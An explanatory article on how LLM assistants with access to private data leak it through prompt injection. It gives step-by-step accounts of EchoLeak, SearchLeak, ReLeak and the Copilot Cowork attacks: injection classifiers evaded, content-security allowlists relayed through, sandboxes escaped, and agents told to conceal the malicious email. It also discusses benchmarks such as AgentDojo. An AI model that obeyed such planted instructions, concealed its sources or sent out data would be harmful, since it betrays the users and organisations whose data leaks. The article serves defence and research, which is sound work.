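# How language models with access to private data can leak it, and what keeping them away from the data costs

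## How private data can leave through a language model

Companies now build large language models into assistants that read a person's email, search an employer's files and carry out tasks on the web. These assistants handle private data, which includes emails, files, records, passwords and anything else that the user or the organisation can read and an attacker cannot. They also handle untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have created, such as a web page or a message from a stranger. An attacker who hides instructions in the untrusted content can sometimes get the assistant to pass on the private data. This technique is called prompt injection, and since 2023 researchers have demonstrated it against products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic, among others.

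Developers can train the model to resist such instructions, close the routes by which data gets out, or keep the model away from the data. Keeping it away seems the most thorough remedy, but it also limits what the model can do, since an assistant that cannot read a user's email cannot summarise it. Engineers have not yet settled how much safety each degree of separation adds or how much useful work it prevents.

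In security, exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone who is not entitled to it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, also uses the word for accidental leaks. In one of its examples, an assistant drafts an email to a man's current manager and mentions that he is talking to other companies about a job. An attacker increases the risk because they can choose what the model reads and try again after a failure.

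### Context, tools and agents

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step, the model uses all the text so far, called its context, to compute which token is likely to come next. The context usually opens with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and then anything the surrounding software has added. A fact can appear in the output only if it is in the context or the model memorised it in training, and memorisation is a separate privacy problem.

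Retrieval is one common way of adding text. Software searches a mailbox, a document store or the web for passages relevant to the request and copies them into the context. Developers can also give the model tools, which are functions, such as a web search or a command to send an email, that they describe to the model in words. When the model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, ordinary software runs the function and copies the result into the context, and the model continues. A language model that calls tools to carry out a task is an agent. Many assistants also have a memory, a store of notes that the software saves in one conversation and copies into the context of a later one.

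The model itself only writes text. Conventional software runs the searches, sends data and opens web pages, and it can check the model's requests before acting on them.

### One email, step by step

Suppose Anna works in a company's personnel office and asks her AI assistant every morning to summarise her new mail. The assistant's software copies the twenty latest messages into the model's context. One of them, from a job applicant, gives the applicant's home address. Another is from a stranger, who needed only Anna's email address to send it. It looks like a newsletter, but it also contains instructions in white letters on a white background, written for any assistant that might process the mail. The instructions are to find an applicant's home address in the other messages and to include in the summary a picture from the stranger's server, with the home address added to the end of the picture's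 web address.

A web address can include extra text, such as search terms, after the names of the server and the page. The model writes Anna's summary and includes the picture's web address, with the applicant's home address as the extra text. Anna's program requests the picture from the server, as it does with every image. The request contains the full web address, so the stranger can read the applicant's home address in the server's log.

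Anna sees a normal summary, though it may have an invisible picture at the bottom. She hasn't clicked or approved anything, so this is a zero-click attack. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the same route. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, and a program can make these requests in the background when it loads an embedded image or previews a link. The conversation need not contain anything suspicious.

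ChatGPT had this flaw for most of 2023. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it to OpenAI early that year but found little interest in fixing it, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same problem, applied a fix in May 2023 that generally stopped images from loading. OpenAI released its first mitigation in December. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) described it as an extra check on whether an image was "safe" before the program displayed it. He thought this slightly odd, since OpenAI could have blocked images from outside servers altogether.

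An outbound channel is anything through which a model's output can reach an outsider. Images are one example, and emails, web searches and public posts are others.

### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

A person reading Anna's mail would see that the stranger has no right to give orders. Comparing language models with databases, which had a similar problem and largely solved it, shows why this is difficult for a model.

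Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a website asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into the text of a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and supplies the name separately. By then the database has already determined which part is the command, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up.

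A language model receives the developer's instructions, Anna's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no such blank to separate them, and it performs the same kind of computation on all of them. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around untrusted text, train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or filter incoming content. But the markers are themselves tokens, and although training makes the model tend to follow them, no software enforces this. David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate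 the remaining risk.

The argument is about guarantees, so it doesn't rule out training that makes successful attacks rare, and training has helped. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attempts the company knows of to extract secrets through ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust up to then on an external prompt injection benchmark.

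Attackers have adapted too. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that looked like ordinary office correspondence about a restructuring and claimed that the assistant was already authorised to process staff details. In testing, it worked half the time when the user made one particular request. Filters rarely catch such messages, because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the surrounding facts. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, was among the targets.

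### The first systematic account

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where someone else's assistant will find it, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers built a chat application on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content, so the tests touched no real system. They also tested Bing Chat by hiding instructions in the HTML comments of web pages on their own computers and opening those pages beside the chat.

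In one Bing Chat session, a researcher played a journalist asking about the weather. Following hidden instructions, the chatbot asked about the user's work and whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link that ended with the name's letters in scrambled order. The instructions gave the model a goal but didn't specify how to persuade the user. In the mock application, a poisoned email led the agent to forward the same injection to people in the address book, making the injection a kind of computer worm. Another injection copied itself into the agent's stored notes and took effect again when the user asked the agent to read them in a new session.

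Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible and easy to write. They remark that their injections often worked on the first attempt at writing them, but they did not measure success rates. They also could not get access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak, a later attack that depended on Copilot reading private files and strangers' emails together.

### Three conditions and a confused deputy

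Two years later Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the problem to three conditions. The system has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it has a way to send the data out. Anna's mailbox met the first two conditions, and the image met the third. The theft fails if any one is missing, so the trifecta can serve as a checklist. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products from 2023 to 2025 and notes that vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. After that fix, the instructions could still fool the model, but it could no longer send the data out.

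That remedy requires somebody to oversee the whole system. Willison particularly worries about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into language models, because it encourages users to combine tools from different vendors. A user who combines one tool that reads private files, another that fetches web pages, and a third that posts messages has assembled the trifecta, and no single vendor can fix it.

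A similar problem arose in computer security long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

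Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its operators and its user, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He favoured replacing bare file names with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user gives the program a token for the file it should write to, and a user without rights to the billing file has no token for it to give.

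Anna's assistant is the same kind of deputy, because it acts with Anna's authority over her mail while taking instructions from a stranger. An engineer could rewrite the compiler's fixed code to keep the two authorities apart, but a language model has no equivalent place to make that fix, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. He also quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant would then have only the access its user would give that stranger.

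### Distance from the data

Few products follow that rule strictly, because an assistant with a stranger's privileges would be little use to Anna. Real designs fall in between, and comparing them requires two more terms. Interpretation is the step where a language model reads text in a way that affects what the system does next. Distance from the data is the number of enforced barriers between interpretation and the private data. This is a working measure, not a standard term in the field. A barrier is enforced if ordinary software upholds it whatever the model writes, so a prompt asking the model to leave personnel files alone does not count.

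Four arrangements, from nearest to farthest, show the range:

1. Private data and untrusted text share one context. This is Anna's assistant as described above, and a single successful injection can put the applicant's address into the output.
2. The data is one tool call away. The model reads the stranger's email with nothing private in its context, though it can request a personnel file. The injection must now produce that request as well, and the software can refuse it or ask Anna.
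3. Only a model without tools reads the data. It can summarise the mail but cannot search, send or open anything, and a separate component takes the actions.
4. No model reads the data. A model writes a plan, such as copying the address from an application form into a database, and ordinary software moves the address without showing it to any model.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, draws on the same idea by having one model plan the work without reading the data.

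Whether leaks become rarer down the list needs testing, and there are reasons to doubt that they always do. A model without tools still writes text, and if Anna's program loads images from that text, the summary is an outbound channel. A model that never sees the data can still write a plan that sends it to the wrong person if an attacker has influenced the plan. Conversely, a model with every file in its context leaks nothing to outsiders if the system has no outbound channel. Utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes correctly, may also fall as the model is kept further from the data, though not necessarily evenly, because a model has to read twenty emails to judge which is urgent but doesn't have to read an address for the system to copy it.

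### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A defence that usually works can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Tests estimate it by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the odds of another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

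1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of leaking data, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. This is why Willison is unimpressed by products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. If 5% get through, 59 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of a leak.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need roughly 600 attempts on Claude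 Opus 4.5, or 34 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Real attackers would probably succeed less often than the contestants, who could see the conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The harmful actions also ranged well beyond data theft and included marking an important email as read.

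The calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% by the eighth. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

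One likely explanation is that the attempts differed in difficulty. If every attack succeeded in 18% of a test's situations and none succeeded in the rest, the average success rate would be 18% on the first try and still 18% on the two-hundredth. When p varies between targets like this, putting the average into the formula overstates the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because p then rises over the attempts. The 95% is best read as a warning about small percentages, and a forecast for a particular product would need tests that repeat the attack on that product. Repeating an attack doesn't help against a barrier that holds every time. If Anna's software refuses to load any image from an outside server, p for that route is zero, however many emails the attacker sends.

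## Microsoft 365 Copilot: private files and strangers' emails read together

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that companies buy for their staff. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the material the employee has permission to open, copies the most relevant passages into the model's context and displays the answer the model writes from them. The search covers the employee's mailbox, files in OneDrive and SharePoint (Microsoft's services for storing and sharing documents) and chats in Teams, Microsoft's messaging program. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to their mailbox, and Copilot may retrieve that text along with the company's own.

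Of the four arrangements described above, this one puts the model nearest to the data. Once a stranger's email and an internal file are in the same context, no software separates them, so Microsoft relied on filters before and after that point. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, reported a chain of flaws that got past all the filters. It named the chain EchoLeak and made it public in June 2025, after Microsoft had released a fix. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* gives it 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of such flaws. The finders' own account, Ravia's (2025) *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the chain step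 by step.

### How the email reached the model

Suppose Anna's employer uses Copilot. A stranger can send Anna an email, but the model reads it only if the search selects it in response to something she asks. Ravia explains the attacker's problem by assuming that Copilot's search relies on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a passage, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search computes an embedding for Anna's question too, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If a and b are two embeddings, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions, then

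cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A short email has one embedding, so a search will find it only if the question is about roughly the same subject.

An attacker who doesn't know what Anna will ask can cover more of the space by sending many emails, or one long email that the search software cuts into chunks, each with its own embedding. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved passages. Aim Labs used one long email. The team first considered spreading the chunks out by garbling them, for example with stray characters or with symbols in place of letters. A language model can usually still read garbled text, but the garbling shifts the text's embedding. In a test with an embedding model from OpenAI, the similarity between a passage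 and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, which was below the score for two unrelated subjects, greeting card messages and the philosophy of science.

The team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't work out where the model would place garbled chunks. Instead, it repeated the same instructions under headings on topics that staff look up, such as procedures for new employees, common personnel questions and leave of absence. If Anna asked how to arrange someone's leave, one of the chunks would look like a guide to doing that. In the demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work, but not how often it would.

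The email also had to get past the classifiers Microsoft runs to keep prompt injections from reaching Copilot's model. A classifier is a program trained to sort text into categories, in this case harmless text and prompt injections. Aim Labs got past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI. The restructuring email that OpenAI described worked in much the same way. Office email is full of requests to find information and put it somewhere, so a classifier strict enough to stop Aim Labs' message would probably stop a lot of real mail too. Ravia adds that training a better classifier would take a large collection of real injections in many languages and tones and on many subjects, and good collections are scarce.

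Copilot normally mentions the sources of its answers, so Anna might have noticed a strange email among them. To prevent this, the researchers wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, for compliance reasons. Copilot followed the instruction and did not mention the email.

### How the data got out

Once the email was in its context, the model had instructions to find the most sensitive information there and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. The attacker did not need to know what the company's files contained, because the model chose the information. It could choose from the whole conversation, everything Copilot had retrieved, and details the software loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

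Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark links, images and headings, and the browser displays the result. Microsoft's software removed links to outside websites from the answers when they were in the usual form, where the address comes straight after the words that the reader clicks. It missed a second form, in which those words carry a label and the address appears elsewhere in the text beside the same label, like a footnote. A first version of the attack used this kind of link, which the user would have had to click. The filter also missed images written in the second form. Browsers load images automatically, so replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click.

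The remaining obstacle was a Content Security Policy, an allowlist that a website sends to the browser with a page. It names the servers from which the page may load images, scripts and other content, and the browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere. Unlike the classifier, the policy does not depend on judging what a text means. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser would not request an image from it, whatever the model wrote.

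The list had about thirty entries, mostly addresses of Microsoft's own services, and some covered every server under a given domain. Aim Labs searched it for a server that would pass a request on. SharePoint could fetch content from any address the caller chose and embed it in a page, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Teams had a similar function without that condition. The browser could request an image from Teams, which the policy permitted, and Microsoft's Teams server would then send a request to the attacker's address with the stolen information attached. The policy didn't block this second request because a Content Security Policy controls only what the browser requests.

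Other companies have made the same mistake. Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, describes a flaw in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Its policy allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, which can store whatever data a request contains. An attacker could collect the contents of a victim's emails in their own form. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had left a domain on its list of allowed domains after the registration expired. Security researchers registered the domain and received customer data in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and then added a separate mechanism to stop its agent from generating links to untrusted sites. An address is safe to allow only if nothing there can forward or store data for an outsider, and whoever maintains the list has to keep checking this.

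### "LLM scope violation" and whether it needs a name

Aim Labs proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for the central step of the attack. Ravia defines it as a case where instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. EchoLeak fits because the email came from outside the company and its instructions referred to material unrelated to the email. Ravia compares this to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to open files for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy again.

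Ravia argues for a separate name because "prompt injection", like "buffer overflow", is too broad a term to build defences around. A buffer overflow is an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. One kind, the stack overflow, affects the part of memory where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. Engineers protect that area with a stack canary, a known value placed next to the data. If the value has changed, the program has written too far, and it stops. Ravia argues that naming the specific error was very important in developing this defence.

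In a commentary with the same title as the disclosure, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) doubted that the pattern was new or needed its own term, since models have never been able to take the source of their tokens into account. He called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta.

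Willison's account seems right about what happens inside the model. A stack canary works because memory has a boundary that ordinary software can check, but a context has no such boundary between the stranger's email and the company's files. Ravia's distinction is more useful outside the model. The software that assembles the context can identify which passages came from outside the company, and it could, for example, block all outgoing data once the context includes a stranger's text. Microsoft researchers have developed a system that labels data by origin and restricts where it can go.

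### Microsoft's statements and the finders' interests

Microsoft acknowledged the flaw and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Ravia reports a stronger statement, that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reports that Microsoft said attackers had not reached sensitive user data. Microsoft is well placed to know, because its Teams servers would have relayed anything stolen by this route, but outsiders cannot check.

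The companies that found these flaws have a commercial interest in them. Aim Labs ended its account of EchoLeak by recommending a guardrail it had developed against scope violations. Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025, sells security products for AI, as do the companies that found most of the later flaws in Copilot. Their descriptions of how the attacks worked are fairly reliable, since Microsoft accepted the reports and fixed the flaws, but their claims about importance deserve more caution. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, though the 2023 image flaw in ChatGPT did not require a click either. The claim depends on a narrower distinction. In earlier demonstrations, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious page or document, or the attacker could extract only a very limited kind of data, whereas EchoLeak required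 only an ordinary question from the user.

### SearchLeak: the same relay idea with one click

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another attack chain in the business version of Copilot. It involves Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. A link to this service can include a search query that runs when the page opens. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms, so an attacker could write instructions into a link and send it to an employee by email or chat. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, so there was no reason for phishing filters to block it. Varonis had earlier found the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked in the business version.

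When the victim clicked, Copilot searched the mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines can be valuable because many services put one-time login codes in them. Microsoft's safeguard against images in answers enclosed the answer in a marker that makes a browser show it as plain text. But the software added the marker only when the answer was complete, while the browser displayed the text as it arrived. The browser therefore requested the image before the marker was added, a flaw programmers call a race condition.

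The request still had to satisfy the Content Security Policy, so SearchLeak sent it through Bing, as EchoLeak had used Teams. The policy permitted images from Bing, whose image search accepts a picture's web address and fetches the picture for analysis. Bing's servers made the request to the attacker's address, and the email title appeared in the attacker's log. Bing was already on the list that Aim Labs published in 2025.

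Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak began with nothing private in the model's context. The model started with the attacker's instructions and had to run a search to get the emails. A check before that search could have stopped the attack, but Copilot made none. It's hard to see how Copilot could ask for approval before every search, because searching the mailbox is what employees use it for. An extra step between the model and the data gives little protection if the software always performs that step on request.

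Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, but its severity ratings differ. Varonis reports that Microsoft rated it critical, and The Next Web explains that this rating comes from Microsoft's own severity system. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it 6.5 (medium) on the CVSS scale because the victim had to click. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), judging that the attack needed no user interaction. Microsoft's score is more accurate on that point, since Varonis describes the attack as needing a click, but it is debatable how much one click on a real Microsoft link should lower the score.

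### ReLeak: three more ways out

The team behind EchoLeak, by then renamed Cato AI Labs, returned to Copilot in the summer of 2026 and published three more zero-click chains on 3 December. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, one year later. All three begin as EchoLeak did. An attacker emails an employee, and Copilot retrieves the unopened email while answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against injection failed to block any of the chains. The chains differ in how they get the data out.

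| Outbound channel | Identifier | Reported patch date |
|---|---|---|
| Connection from Copilot's code interpreter to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |
| Link inside a document that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Image that Bing fetched from an outside server | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |

The dates in the table come from Faisal, who matches each one to its flaw. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the same three dates without matching them to the flaws.

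The Bing chain closely resembles SearchLeak, except that the employee didn't have to click a link. Copilot put private information into the address of an image, the employee's browser loaded the image through Bing, and Microsoft's servers passed the data to the attacker. Cato sent its reports to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, after Varonis had announced that SearchLeak was fixed. Microsoft's June repairs had not stopped Bing from acting as a relay.

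In the document chain, Microsoft's servers sent the data out. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, where the servers process them in the background. The injected email led Copilot to save a file containing a link with private data in its address, and the background processing followed the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article on the news site SecurityLab, reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A filter on Copilot's answers would not have caught this, because the link was in the file, and the Content Security Policy would not have applied, because no browser made the request.

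The code interpreter runs Python programs that the model writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves it, but Cato's researchers found a way through the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's CVSS severity score is 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4. It shows that a barrier described as enforced can still fail, because the software behind it can have faults. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw there.

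Cato's researchers directed AI agents to look for these weaknesses. The agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and used them to adjust the next attempt. The formula for independent attempts understates the danger from an attacker who learns from failures in this way.

Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published its findings. The summary of Faisal's article attributes the statement about customers to Microsoft, but the body attributes it to Cato. Microsoft says in its advisory that customers do not need to do anything, because the fixes are on its own servers.

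### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Copilot Cowork is a newer Microsoft product that carries out longer tasks with the employee's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting a message in Teams. However, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that the agent could send messages to the employee's own inbox or Teams account without asking, and that users had no setting to change this.

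Even messages that an assistant sends only to its own user may need approval, because they could contain images from outside servers. In the demonstration, the employee had uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, that came from the internet and contained an injection. The employee then asked for a summary of the week's work, and the agent collected download links for recent files and put them in the addresses of images in a Teams message. When the employee opened the message, the program displaying it requested the images from the attacker's server, which gave the attacker the links. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, took the case as evidence that preventing data theft remains the biggest challenge in designing agents.

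Each of these download links works like a capability in Hardy's sense. The model could leak a file by putting its link in the message, without copying or even reading the contents. Keeping a document's text out of the model's context doesn't keep the document private if the model can get a link that opens it and pass that link on.

The injection took up five of the skill's 81 lines, and the attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Five trials are too few for a precise estimate, but they make a low success rate unlikely, since even an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row only about once in twenty. PromptArmor first let the product choose between two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and then repeated the test with Opus 4.7 alone. Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, followed the same injection and leaked more documents because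 it searched more thoroughly. The risk grows if an employee schedules the weekly summary to run automatically, because nobody is there to notice something odd and stop it.

PromptArmor presented this as a risk in the product's design, not a single bug that Microsoft could repair, and it reported no fix. It advised limiting employees' access to files and, where necessary, blocking downloads from SharePoint. Blocking downloads would keep the agent from obtaining download links, but employees can then view the affected files only in a browser, and they can't download, print or sync them or open them in Word or Excel.

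PromptArmor also found a flaw in Cowork that Microsoft did repair. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a service that moves files between the agent's sandbox and outside storage. The service had internet access and accepted any web address as the source of a file, so a malicious script in a skill could use it to fetch commands from an attacker's server and send back the results, including emails and files. Background processes kept running after the employee pressed the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the repair on 19 August.

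In the same month, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described an attack by the security company Rubrik in which a malicious document opened a live channel into an employee's Copilot session. The attacker could search for valuable data by reading each answer and deciding what to ask next, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to settle every instruction in advance and hope that the context contained something valuable.

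### What the patches changed

Microsoft could have repaired EchoLeak by blocking the route by which data left or by keeping strangers' emails apart from internal files. Ravia does not say which it did, and Varonis does not describe the repair of SearchLeak. But more than a year after EchoLeak became public, Cato could still send an email from outside, have Copilot retrieve it alongside company data and get the model to follow the email's instructions, so the fix had not separated the two.

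The dates of the ReLeak patches also suggest that Microsoft fixed the attack routes one at a time. The three chains began the same way but ended differently. If the patch of 17 September had separated outside email from internal data, or reliably stopped the model from obeying such email, the document and Bing chains would have failed too, and Microsoft would have had little reason to issue separate fixes for them in November. The September patch seems to have repaired only the code interpreter. The November fixes may have done more than close the other two routes, but nobody has yet published an attack that would test this.

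Closing routes is reasonable because each repair stops a working attack, and Willison considers the outbound channel generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. But he means removing the whole channel, and Microsoft has been removing parts of it. Teams, Bing, the processing of saved documents and Cowork's file service all had a legitimate reason to fetch web addresses, but an attacker who could choose the address could use any of them to send data out. New features add more routes. Copilot could leak data through documents only because Microsoft had given it the ability to create them. Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat, by contrast, closed the image route for every server, but users lost the images.

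The patches to Copilot seem to have inconvenienced users very little. They required no action from customers, and neither Faisal nor Antipov mentions a lost feature. Separating private files from strangers' emails would inconvenience users more, because some of Copilot's most useful work depends on reading them together. For example, if a supplier emails to say that a price has gone up, an employee may want to know whether the signed contract allows it, and the model has to read both the email and the contract to answer.

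## Experiments that measure how often agents leak the data they see

The researchers who attacked Copilot needed only one success to prove that an attack worked, but estimating how often an agent leaks data takes many runs. Those runs also need data that can leak without harming anyone. Researchers therefore build simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and web pages, fill them with invented details, and count how often a prompt injection makes the agent leak those details.

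### AgentDojo

Much of this work uses AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite that gives an agent 74 tools in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and file storage; the messaging program Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The tools read and change a software record of every email, appointment and payment in each setting.

The first version had 97 user tasks, such as counting the appointments on a given day or paying a bill. It also had injection tasks, which are goals for an attacker, such as getting the agent to email a security code to an outside address. The software inserts the attacker's instructions at marked places in the simulated data, such as the body of an email or the text of a web page. The suite pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. Banking, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks,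 which makes 144 pairs. The first version had 629 pairs, and the version that *SecOPD* (2026) used has 949.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the record and the agent's answer. It checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker asked, for instance by looking for an email to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because a successful injection might fool it too. These checks give three measures. The attack success rate is the share of all pairs in which the agent does what the attacker asked. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.

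The most successful of the 2024 attacks was a message that pretended to come from the user and asked the model to do another job first. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of pairs when it gave the correct names for the user and the model. Addressing GPT-4o as Claude roughly halved the rate. The attacker's share of the text probably mattered as well, since 92% of attacks worked in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled a large part of what the tools returned. One travel attack asked the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. It never succeeded, often because the agent did only one of the two tasks.

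A tool filter worked particularly well among the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, reducing the attack success rate to 7.5%. Before reading anything untrusted, the model chooses the tools it needs for the user's task, and the software withholds the rest. An agent summarising email, for example, gets the tool for reading messages but not the one for sending them. The model keeps its access to the private data but loses one way to send it out. The filter can't help if the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the pairs of tasks and attacks. It also fails when the agent must read something first to know which tools it needs.

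Many of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo are payments, bookings or phishing messages, so its attack success rate doesn't measure how often agents leak data. The original goals that do involve a leak usually target data such as a security code that arrived in an email. They don't test whether an agent will give away what it has learned about the user while working.

### The banking study

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) adapted AgentDojo's banking setting to measure how often agents leak the data they see. They paired its 16 user tasks with four new injections, making 64 scenarios, and ran them on six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 4. Each injection told the agent to email some of the customer's details to an outside address before doing what the customer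 wanted. The first requested the account balance and home address, the second the balance and password, the third all three, and the fourth only the password. They counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked any of the customer's details.

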